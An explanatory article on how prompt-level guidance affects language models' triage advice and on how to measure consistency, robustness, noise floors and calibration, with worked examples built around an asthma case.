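# Guidance layers and the reliability of language models in high-stakes decisions

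## What a guidance layer is and what it is meant to improve

A guidance layer is a set of instructions or fixed steps that a developer adds around a language model at the time of use to improve its decisions. A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, using patterns its developer extracted from very large amounts of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Training stores the patterns in numbers called weights. A guidance layer changes the model's input or the form its answer must take, and leaves the weights unchanged.

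"Guidance layer" has no standard meaning. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) uses "guidance" for information about setting and method that a user supplies before a model writes statistical code. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses "prompt constraint" for any instruction that shapes the output beyond the core task. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) uses "guardrails" for training, prompting and output filters. Evidence about one of these does not apply to the others, so a claim that guidance works means little unless it specifies the guidance text or procedure, the models, and what the guidance was compared with.

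### From a patient's question to the advice

Suppose a 36-year-old man with asthma is wheezing and has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. He asks a health chatbot whether he needs to be seen, and how soon. This is a triage question, which is about how urgently he needs care. A diagnosis matters only insofar as it helps determine that urgency.

The chatbot's operator has written a system prompt, a block of text that the software places before the man's message and that users normally do not see. It may describe the assistant's role, list the levels of urgency or rule out certain kinds of advice. The model replies to the combined text, and the man reads the reply and decides whether to go to hospital, with no clinician involved.

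The asthma case comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The test used four levels of advice: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians placed the case at the emergency level, but ChatGPT Health gave less urgent advice in 28 of 32 responses.

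Not every clinician would count all 28 as errors. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same cases to six other models. The physician who audited the answers did not accept that the emergency department was the only defensible advice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues also point out in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) that OpenAI has not disclosed the service's system prompt, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the advice was due to the model and how much to the text around it.

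### Sampling, temperature and what an instruction can do

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software randomly picks one according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce different advice on different occasions.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose the operator asks for a single letter, and the model gives the emergency letter a probability of 0.6 and the 24–48-hour letter 0.4. At a temperature of 1, four runs in ten return the less urgent advice. At 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.69 and 0.31. Close to zero, the model returns the emergency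 letter almost every time. If the original probabilities were reversed, it would return the less urgent letter almost every time. Lowering the temperature therefore makes answers more consistent but does not affect whether the most likely answer is right.

Operators cannot always remove the variation. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0. Cohere's *predictable outputs* page describes a seed, a number that makes the random draw repeatable, but adds that model updates may invalidate it. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a developer reported an error message stating that GPT-5-mini accepts only the default temperature of 1.

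An instruction changes the model's input, which changes the same probabilities. If the operator adds a sentence telling the model to send patients with breathing trouble to the emergency department, the probability of the emergency letter may rise from 0.6 to, say, 0.95. The model would still return the other letter in about one run in twenty, because nothing blocks it. Ramnauth and colleagues write that prompts can request a behaviour but "cannot guarantee compliance".

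*IH-Benchmark* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the gap by measuring how often models keep to a constraint in the system prompt when the user's message conflicts with it. Average compliance rose from 78.3% with a simply worded constraint to 93.2% with a stricter one, but fell to 85.0% with the strictest, so firmer wording is not always more effective. One model, DeepSeek V3.1, dropped from 88.6% to 41.1% between the two stricter versions. These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary triage, because the benchmark's conflicts were deliberate and a worried patient is rarely trying to override anything.

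### Four kinds of guidance

The simplest guidance layer is a single instruction that tells the model how to approach the decision. Yamin and colleagues told models in ordinary language how many times more or less serious it is to miss a patient who needs emergency care than to refer one who doesn't need it. When they called a missed emergency five or ten times as serious, GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, sent roughly 50% more of the true emergencies to emergency care, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

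A sequence of prompts spreads the work over several steps, each building on the previous reply. The triage assistant might first list the warning signs in the man's message, then name what is missing, and only then recommend a level of urgency. *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* (Jadad, 2025) describes a longer sequence, with seven stages, inside a "five-layer architecture".

Input rewriting changes the user's question rather than the model's instructions. The software, or another model, puts the question into a standard form before the model answers. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied descriptions that convey the same odds in different words, such as "60% chance of a favorable outcome" and "40% chance of not achieving the favorable outcome". Across seven models, the recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of comparisons.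 The paper's rewriting method, called canonicalization, always states both probabilities so that the user's choice of wording matters less.

A rewritten case may not describe the same patient as the original. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a language model turn 60 structured cases into patient-style messages, under a protocol that forbade adding or removing any fact. A physician found that eight of the rewrites had changed the urgency or the content, and the researchers replaced them. A live service would need some way to catch such changes before the model answers.

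A required output form prescribes the shape of the answer, such as exactly one of four urgency labels. The operator can ask for the form in the prompt or enforce it while the model generates text. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes enforcement through a formal grammar, which restricts the model to strings that the grammar accepts. This guarantees that the patient's case receives one of the four labels, but not that the label is correct.

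The answer format also affects the measured advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own version of the asthma case and ran it 25 times with a required letter answer and 25 times with free text. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency level in 4 of the letter runs and all 25 of the free-text runs, while two Claude models chose it every time in both formats. On the 60 cases from the ChatGPT Health study, however, six models given the patient-style messages scored higher with a forced letter (84.4%) than in free text (78.7%). The scoring method may explain part of that difference. In 60% of the free-text answers, the more urgent advice depended on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading, but two of the six models, acting as judges, had to convert every free-text answer into a single level. Requiring a letter makes advice easier to score, but it also removes conditions that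 a patient might need.

Real systems often combine these kinds, and a system prompt can contain several at once.

### Retraining and outside checks

Retraining changes the model's weights. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. The change applies wherever anyone uses the model, and no one has to add text to each conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues note that retraining still gives only statistical assurance of how the model will behave, because training examples cover only a sparse sample of the situations it will encounter. Training also limits what guidance can do afterwards. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a system prompt may fail to override values that training has built in.

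An outside check is separate software that inspects the user's message or the model's output. A filter such as Meta's Llama Guard checks text against categories of harm and blocks or flags any that matches. In triage, the model could report the probability that the man needs emergency care, and a fixed rule could refer every patient whose probability is above a chosen threshold. The rule applies even when the model fails to follow its instructions, but it depends on the accuracy of the estimate and on whether its designers foresaw the case. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared two chatbots with the rule-based symptom checker of NHS 111, the British telephone and online health service. For one of five emergencies, a sudden rise of pressure in the eye, the checker advised a call with a nurse, while both chatbots advised going to the emergency department.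 Five cases are too few to rank the systems, but this one shows that fixed rules can also miss an emergency.

### What guidance is meant to improve

Accuracy is the share of answers that match an accepted standard, such as the urgency level physicians agreed on. Consistency is how often repeated runs of the same input give the same answer. Robustness is how often the answer stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as when the patient writes anxiously instead of calmly or gives the same facts in another order.

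The asthma runs show that accuracy, consistency and robustness are separate properties. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the emergency level in all 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, and chose that level in all 25 when it answered in free text. Its judgment of whether the case was an emergency was perfectly consistent within each format, but it was accurate only in free text and was not robust to the change of format. A model can also be mostly accurate but inconsistent. If it is right nine times out of ten on every case, its accuracy is 90%, yet a patient who asks twice may get two different answers.

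A model can also be accurate without being robust. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with practising physicians on triage decisions. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 91.7% on the original cases, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%. Its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the patient's description became more emotional or colloquial. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy of the five but never lost more than 3.6 points. A change of tone might carry clinical information, so the researchers repeated the comparison on cases where the physicians' majority view had stayed the same. On those cases, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and MedGemma lost 1.3, averaged over changes of tone and gender.

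Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated assistant gives each patient in a group a 20% chance of needing emergency care, about 20% of them will need it. Distinguishing urgent cases from mild ones is a separate skill. Yamin and colleagues found that all their models ranked patients by urgency very well, but most gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Conversely, 64 of the 576 cases in their main set were emergencies, so an assistant that answered "11%" for every patient would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying who needed emergency care.

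Reliability is the broadest of these terms. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability (which includes calibration) and safety, which means limiting the harm when something fails. The paper treats accuracy separately because a system with modest abilities can be highly reliable within its range. An example would be a triage assistant that handles only a few conditions, recognises when a patient has a different one, and refers that patient to a nurse.

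### Why high stakes change the problem

A decision is high-stakes when errors are harmful, some are far worse than others, and people often discover them too late to undo the harm. For example, a man with asthma might ask a model whether to go to hospital. If he goes needlessly, he loses an evening and the emergency department has less capacity for other patients. If he stays at home on the model's advice, he may learn that it was wrong only when his breathing fails, and he may die. Unlike a programmer, who can test a model's code before using it, he can't test the advice before acting on it.

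Unequal costs mean that the right advice depends on more than the probability of an emergency. In standard decision theory, as Yamin and colleagues set it out, an assistant should refer a patient when that probability exceeds

*cost of an unnecessary referral ÷ (cost of an unnecessary referral + cost of a missed emergency).*

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referring a patient is a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of an emergency. If the unnecessary referral is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10 in 11. Two clinicians who agree on a patient's condition can therefore disagree on the advice, and a model given no priority still makes some trade-off between the two errors. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies and referred about 10% of non-emergencies. The other models Yamin and colleagues plotted caught 94–100% of emergencies and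 referred 12–28% of non-emergencies, without any instruction about priorities.

A guidance layer should be judged on whether it improves decisions and whether the improvement is dependable. It can improve decisions on one kind of case and worsen them on another. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage assistants for patients, prompting raised the share of non-urgent-care cases that models identified from 47.8% to 73.4%, but lowered the share for patients who could look after themselves from 54.7% to 45.3%. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how harmful or wasteful it is to send patients to a doctor when they could look after themselves.

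Making a model dependable is harder than improving its average performance. In experiments by Yamin and colleagues, the instruction about how serious each error is moved GPT-5.4 close to the requested priorities, but it had a weaker effect on Claude models and hardly any on GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning. Without such an instruction, recent models still sometimes give advice that is not urgent enough. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a comparison on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 did so in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Even if guidance cut the rate to 1%, a service that answered 100,000 emergency questions would give 1,000 patients advice that was not urgent enough.

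## How consistency and robustness are measured

An operator might send the asthma patient's message to a triage chatbot five times and get four replies that recommend the emergency department and one that recommends an appointment within 24–48 hours. A consistency measure summarizes in a single number how much such replies agree. A robustness measure summarizes how much they agree across two or more versions of the message. Replies to different versions can differ through random variation alone, so an evaluator has to measure that variation separately from the effect of rewording.

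### Repeated runs of one input

Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two runs of the same input give different answers. If the model gives answer *i* with probability *pᵢ*, two independent runs both give that answer with probability *pᵢ*². Adding up over all the possible answers gives the chance that the runs agree, so

*pairwise disagreement = 1 − Σ pᵢ²*.

The result is zero if the model always gives the same answer. Its maximum is 0.5 with two possible answers and 0.75 with four levels of urgency.

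With only a few runs, counting pairs is better than putting the observed shares into the formula. Five runs form ten pairs, and in the asthma example four of those pairs disagree, which gives 0.40. Using the shares 0.8 and 0.2 in the formula would give only 0.32, because that also compares each run with itself.

Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. It equals −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the proportion of responses that give answer *i*. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of possible answers puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Entropy responds more strongly to an occasional stray answer than pairwise disagreement does. Both measures count a switch between "emergency department" and "monitor at home" the same as one between neighbouring levels, so a triage evaluator may want to weight each disagreement by its seriousness.

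Measures of consistency and robustness do not depend on which answer is right. If a question has an accepted answer and the model gives it with probability *p*, the chance that it gives that answer in all of *k* independent runs is *pᵏ*.

| Probability of right and wrong answer | Pairwise disagreement | Scaled entropy | Chance of eight right answers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 92% |
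| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 43% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 2% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

The 43% in the second row is right only if the runs are independent and the model has a 90% chance of success on the case in question. A model with an average accuracy of 90% might instead always succeed on 90 cases out of 100 and always fail on the other ten, and then 90% of the cases would produce eight right answers in a row. Only repeated runs of each case can distinguish this model from one that has a 90% chance of success on every case.

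Another common measure is total agreement, the share of questions on which every run gives the same answer. It can only stay level or fall as runs are added, so a figure for five runs is not comparable with one for ten. Total agreement can show inconsistency that accuracy misses. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) ran open models five times at a temperature of 0.7 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. Although the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B varied by only 2.32 percentage points between runs, just 54.4% of pairs of its answers to the same question matched, and it gave the same answer in all five runs on 37.9% of the questions.

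### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

A temperature of 0 removes the random draw, but identical inputs can still produce different replies because the computer's arithmetic involves rounding.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with three numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format that many systems use to run language models. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then 1 gives about 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. A language model performs vast numbers of such additions, and their order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. The differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word. In one example, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one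 run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in another.

The same researchers ran four open models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, which is the number of requests handled together. On AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. The variation disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic. A similar-sized model that does not write out long reasoning had a standard deviation of only 1.71 points in BF16. Longer replies contain more near-ties, and an early change can affect everything after it.

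A user of a hosted model cannot control these conditions. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that Willison (2025) quotes on his software blog, attribute most of the variation to server load, which continually changes the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but the user's request lands in a different batch each time.

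Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, confirmed this on small open models. They ran each text alone twice and found no differences. When they ran the same texts in batches of 32, the most likely next token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps in one model, always where the top two candidates had been almost tied. That is only 0.19% of steps, but a reply has many steps, and on a set of school mathematics problems 53.8% of the replies differed at some point when the batch size changed from 1 to 32. Many of those differences would not have affected the final answer, which is why Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measure agreement separately for the full text and for the answer extracted from it. They found that the answers varied too, and that accuracy on a task differed by up to 15% across ten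 runs of five models at supposedly deterministic settings. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that such differences compound from one turn to the next in longer conversations.

An evaluator therefore has to measure the noise floor, which is the disagreement between repeated runs of the same input, even at temperature 0. The test conditions should match actual use. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching altered the calculations at more than half of the steps when a text was 256 tokens long, but at none when it was 512 tokens long, because of how the software divided up the work. Testing only at the longer length would have suggested a noise floor of zero.

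### Flip rate and net drift

Researchers measure robustness by giving the model pairs of equivalent inputs, which are two versions of a question with the same decision-relevant information. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the model's recommendation differs. Net drift is the difference between the two versions in how often the model gives a particular recommendation, such as "go to the emergency department", across all pairs.

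The table shows three invented triage systems, each tested on 100 patients whose messages exist in a calm and an anxious version.

| System | Emergency advice, calm version | Emergency advice, anxious version | Patients whose advice changed | Flip rate | Net drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 20 towards emergency, 20 away from it | 40% | 0 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 20 towards emergency, none away from it | 20% | +20 points |
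| C, which always says "see a doctor" | 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 0 |

System A gives 40 of the 100 patients different advice depending on how they write, but the changes cancel out, so the average shows no effect of tone. System B changes its advice for only 20 patients, but always in the same direction. A hospital manager planning capacity needs to know the net drift, because system B would fill more beds if patients became more anxious. Individual patients are affected by the flips. Many published robustness figures compare average accuracy between conditions, so they measure a form of net drift and miss flips that cancel out.

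Because the two kinds of error have unequal costs, an evaluator should report the flips in each direction as well as their total.

### Separating the wording from the noise

A raw flip rate mixes the effect of the wording with random variation. If a model chose between two answers with equal probability whatever the wording, about half of the pairs would still show a flip. To separate the two effects, researchers can run each version of a message several times and compare the disagreement between versions with the disagreement within each version.

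Let *pᵢ* be the probability of answer *i* for one version and *qᵢ* its probability for the other. One run of each gives the same answer with probability Σ *pᵢqᵢ*, so the cross-input disagreement is 1 − Σ *pᵢqᵢ*. The same-input disagreements are 1 − Σ *pᵢ*² and 1 − Σ *qᵢ*², and their average is the noise floor:

*noise floor = 1 − ½(Σ pᵢ² + Σ qᵢ²)*.

Subtracting the noise floor from the cross-input disagreement gives

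*½(Σ pᵢ² + Σ qᵢ²) − Σ pᵢqᵢ = ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²*.

The excess disagreement is therefore half the squared distance between the two answer distributions. It is zero if changing the wording leaves every answer's probability the same, and positive otherwise.

Suppose the model answers yes with probability 0.9 for one wording and 0.6 for the other, and otherwise answers no. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, so they disagree with probability 0.42. Two runs with the same wording disagree with probability 0.18 for the first wording and 0.48 for the second, which averages 0.33. The excess is 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09. The formula gives the same result, because the yes and no probabilities each differ by 0.3, and half of (0.3² + 0.3²) is 0.09. Most of the 42% flip rate in this example comes from ordinary variation between runs.

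In the asthma case, by contrast, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency level in 4 of 25 letter runs and all 25 free-text runs. A letter run and a free-text run therefore differed on whether the case was an emergency 84% of the time. Two letter runs differed 28% of the time and two free-text runs never did, so averaging the two rates gives a noise floor of 14%. The remaining 70 percentage points are the effect of the format. Zhang and colleagues likewise compared 34.32% disagreement between gain and loss wordings with a noise floor of 7.12%, measured at temperature 0.

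The calculation requires at least two runs of each version and must be done for each case before averaging. Pooling all patients first would let shifts in opposite directions cancel, as they do in net drift. In a small sample, the estimated excess can be slightly negative by chance.

Excess disagreement also understates small changes in probability, because it squares them, and these changes can matter in high-stakes use. If a new wording raises the chance of missing an emergency from 1% to 5%, the model misses five times as many emergencies, but the excess disagreement is only 0.04², or 0.16 percentage points. Evaluators should also report the rate of the dangerous answer under each wording.

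### Many wordings and free-text answers

Patients describe the same problem in far more than two ways. Evaluators can average the disagreement over all pairs of wordings. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) instead average the answer probabilities over 30 rewordings of the instructions and calculate the scaled entropy of the result, which they call sensitivity. Calculating sensitivity does not require the right answers, so a developer can use it to find questions to examine more closely.

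The researchers tried this with Llama 3 on sorting questions by the type of answer they require. The ten most sensitive questions all asked for dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?", and the model did not reliably put them in the intended category, "Number". Across the ten questions and 30 rewordings, it was right 152 times out of 300. After the researchers added a sentence saying that dates count as numbers, it was right 259 times. They had written the sentence for those ten questions, so the improvement on new date questions might be smaller.

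Entropy over rewordings alone cannot separate the effect of wording from noise. The coin-tossing model would have the highest possible sensitivity even if wording had no effect on it. Errica and colleagues limited this problem by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the random seed. They also use "consistency" differently, to mean how similarly a model treats different questions in the same category.

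Free-text answers rarely match word for word. The usual solution is to score the similarity of two replies between 0 and 1 and average over all pairs:

*semantic consistency = average of s(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs of replies yᵢ and yⱼ*.

The result depends on how the similarity score *s* is calculated. Nalbandyan and colleagues use exact matches for multiple-choice letters, and for mathematics they use software that recognises equivalent expressions, such as ½ and 0.5. Medical advice is harder to score because replies with similar wording can recommend different actions. "Go to the emergency department now" and "Go to the emergency department now if the inhaler stops helping" share most of their words, but a patient could reasonably stay at home after reading the second. It is safer to score whether two replies recommend the same action than whether their wording is similar. If another language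 model does the scoring, its errors affect the result, so the evaluator should have it score some replies twice and compare a sample of its scores with clinicians' judgments.

For safety, the worst case may matter more than the average over wordings. Nalbandyan and colleagues report the lowest and highest accuracy across changes of wording, answer order and random seed. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, Yi-1.5 34B scored between 60.6% and 71.1%, and Llama-3 70B between 68.8% and 72.4%. The models' highest scores are about one point apart, while their lowest are about eight points apart.

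A model's lowest average accuracy under any wording is still a lenient standard. Suppose a model is right on 90% of cases under each of three wordings but fails on a different 10% each time. Its lowest accuracy is 90%, but it gets only 70% of cases right under every wording. This second figure is closer to what a patient would want to know. It can only stay the same or fall as researchers add wordings, so it is meaningful only when reported with the number of wordings and where they came from.

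The choice of which prompt wordings to include can change the result considerably. Nalbandyan and colleagues excluded one of their ten prompts from the multiple-choice analysis because it sharply lowered every model's accuracy and they wanted to avoid exaggeration. The prompt told the model to reply with only a single letter, which may have left no room for working out the answer. Excluding it makes sense when estimating typical performance, but it was the most informative of the ten for a worst-case estimate, and an operator who wants easily readable output might well write something similar.

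### Positive controls

System C, which gives everyone the same advice, to see a doctor, has a flip rate of zero, no net drift and no disagreement between runs. It scores perfectly on every measure so far, but it would send a patient who cannot breathe to a routine appointment. Errica and colleagues note that a model that always predicts the same category would have a sensitivity of about zero.

Evaluators can detect such a system with a positive control, a change in the facts that should change the answer. For the asthma patient, the evaluator might replace "I can still speak in full sentences" with "I can't finish a sentence without stopping for breath". The physicians who set the standard should agree in advance that the change moves the case to a higher level of urgency. The score is the share of such pairs for which the model's advice changes in the right direction, which would be zero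 for System C.

The factual changes used as controls should be similar in length and prominence to the rewordings. If the rewordings are subtle and the factual changes are glaring, a model that responds only to dramatic words will do well on both. Some controls should also make the case less urgent, because otherwise a model that becomes more cautious after any edit will appear to respond well. Each version needs repeated runs, since a model that answers at random will sometimes change its advice in the right direction.

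Positive controls are especially important when testing guidance layers. An instruction such as "when in doubt, refer the patient to a doctor" can reduce the flip rate just by pushing more answers into one category. If the model also responds less to the positive controls, the guidance has made it less sensitive to the patient's condition, and the lower flip rate is not an improvement.

### Repeatable but wrong

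*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) found an extreme gap between consistency and accuracy in a task with a known answer. The models had to select genes from a table of statistical results according to stated rules. DESeq2, a standard statistics program, supplied the correct selection. Riasat ran each of several prompts ten times on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

She compared lists of genes with the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. A value of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0 means they share no genes. She used the index to measure consistency by comparing two runs, and accuracy by comparing a run with the reference.

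| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold: match with reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Relaxed threshold: match with reference | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Top 20 borderline genes: match with reference | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Top 20 borderline genes: match between runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Match between two wordings of a ranking prompt | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

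On the borderline genes, each of the three models gave the same list in every run, but only Gemini's was correct. Anyone who trusted an answer because it stayed the same would have been wrong about the other two. Claude also gave identical lists under two wordings of a ranking prompt. It therefore passed a test of repeatability and a test of robustness, but it matched the reference on none of the three selection tasks. On another ranking task, it named 20 genes per run that were not in the table. Checking the list against the table would catch that error, but repeating the question would not.

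The results are weak evidence about how these models compare in general, because they come from a single dataset and a score of 0.00 can mean either an empty list or a wrong one. They do strongly support the claim that a model can give repeatable output and still fail completely, since one clear case is enough to show this.

The comparison of wordings is harder to interpret because, as Riasat acknowledges, one prompt emphasised statistical significance and the other emphasised the size of the effect. A gene can rank high on one and low on the other. Gemini's score of 0.08 may show that it is fragile, or that it followed two different instructions. Researchers have to establish that both inputs specify the same task before they call a change of answer a failure of robustness.

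### Is sensitivity to wording a scoring artefact?

Some of the measured prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring methods. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of it does. They gave seven models, now old, questions from six tests, using 12 prompt templates for each, and compared two ways of scoring the answers.

The traditional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options and counts the most probable as its answer, without using a written reply. Other methods search a written reply for an expected pattern. These rigid methods may count a right answer as wrong if a new template leads the model to express it in another form. The alternative is to let the model reply freely and have a second language model judge whether the reply matches the correct answer.

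On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under traditional scoring. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points under the language-model judge. The judge also made the ranking of four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. Replacing the judge with another model made little difference. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the traditional method already recognised equivalent expressions, and both methods found little variation. Poor scoring is therefore a convincing explanation for the large swings.

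The standard deviation of accuracy can be low even when individual answers change, because it is based on averages, in which flips in opposite directions cancel. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each test under all 12 prompt templates. They found that 73% of the questions were either right under every template or wrong under every template, while the other 27% were right under some and wrong under others. The share of questions with mixed results was 14% on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average accuracy hardly moved, and 48% on GPQA Diamond, a harder science test.

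Hua and colleagues interpret the same figures as a sign that templates have minimal impact, which is reasonable for ranking models. But someone who asks about one decision gets one answer, and the average over thousands of other questions doesn't help them if their question is among those that change. The 27% is also not a pure measure of the effect of wording. A question counts as changed if any one of the 12 templates produces a different result, and some changes may come from human marking errors or from the variation that remains at temperature 0. Without repeated runs of each template, there is no estimate of this noise to subtract.

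The *SCORE* evaluation also tests the artefact explanation, because Nalbandyan and colleagues let the models write out replies and then extracted the final answers. They still found considerable inconsistency. In mathematics, where their software recognised equivalent expressions, no model gave matching answers in more than 69.8% of pairs across ten prompts. Some of those prompts told the model to reason step by step and others did not, which changes how the model works as well as how the question reads. When only the random seed changed, the highest rate of matching pairs was 74.6%. This suggests that much of the inconsistency across mathematics prompts would have occurred without any rewording, although the repeated runs used a temperature of 0.7 and the two figures may not come from the same model.

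The two sides largely measure different things. Careful scoring removes most of the variation in average accuracy, but the result on a substantial share of individual questions still depends on the prompt or on chance. For decision support, the practical solution is to have the model give its recommendation in fixed categories, or have people check a sample of the extracted recommendations, and then report flips in individual cases against a measured noise floor.

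### Capability and reliability in AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues combined several of these measures into a profile for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks. Their twelve metrics all run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

| Dimension | Metric | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
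| Consistency | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often the agent uses each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions, based on the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other |
| Consistency | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
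| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio after rewording the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score | Three comparisons of the agent's stated confidence with its actual success |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | One minus the average severity of the violations, in tasks that have one |

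The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web research and work with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the others contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers also gave each agent five rewordings of each task and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

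Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over these two years. The overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The newer models broke fewer rules and gave more realistic estimates of their confidence, but an agent that could solve a task still often failed it on another attempt. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but carried them out in a different order. Most coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but their response to reworded instructions varied considerably between models.

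The three robustness metrics compare average accuracy, so they measure a form of net drift. If rewording the prompts made an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, it would still get a perfect score for prompt robustness. The near-perfect results for faults and altered formats may therefore hide changes in performance on individual tasks.

With two possible outcomes, outcome consistency equals one minus twice the pairwise disagreement, so an agent that always fails scores 1. If its success rate on a task rises from zero to 50%, its consistency falls from 1 to 0, although it has become more useful. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because the formula uses the observed shares of successes and failures and so compares each run with itself as well as with the others.

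This complicates one of the study's more surprising results, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that smaller models fail the hard tasks every time, while larger ones sometimes succeed. Comparing models only on tasks where their success rates are similar would help distinguish the two explanations. An operator choosing a model should also look at the share of tasks that succeed in all five runs, since consistent failure does not raise that figure.

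## How to test whether the guidance caused an improvement

Suppose the operator of a triage chatbot adds a rule to the system prompt telling it to advise patients to go to the emergency department if they are short of breath and a rescue inhaler has not helped. Over the next month, the chatbot misses fewer emergencies. The rule may be the reason, but the provider may also have updated the model that month, the patients may have had more obvious symptoms, or any extra paragraph might have had the same effect. To tell these explanations apart, the operator needs an experiment in which only the guidance differs.

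### A controlled experiment with four arms

An arm is one version of the system under test. Testing the rule takes four.

| Arm | What the system does |
|---|---|
| No guidance | The model answers without the rule |
| Irrelevant text | The model answers with unrelated text, as long as the rule, in its prompt |
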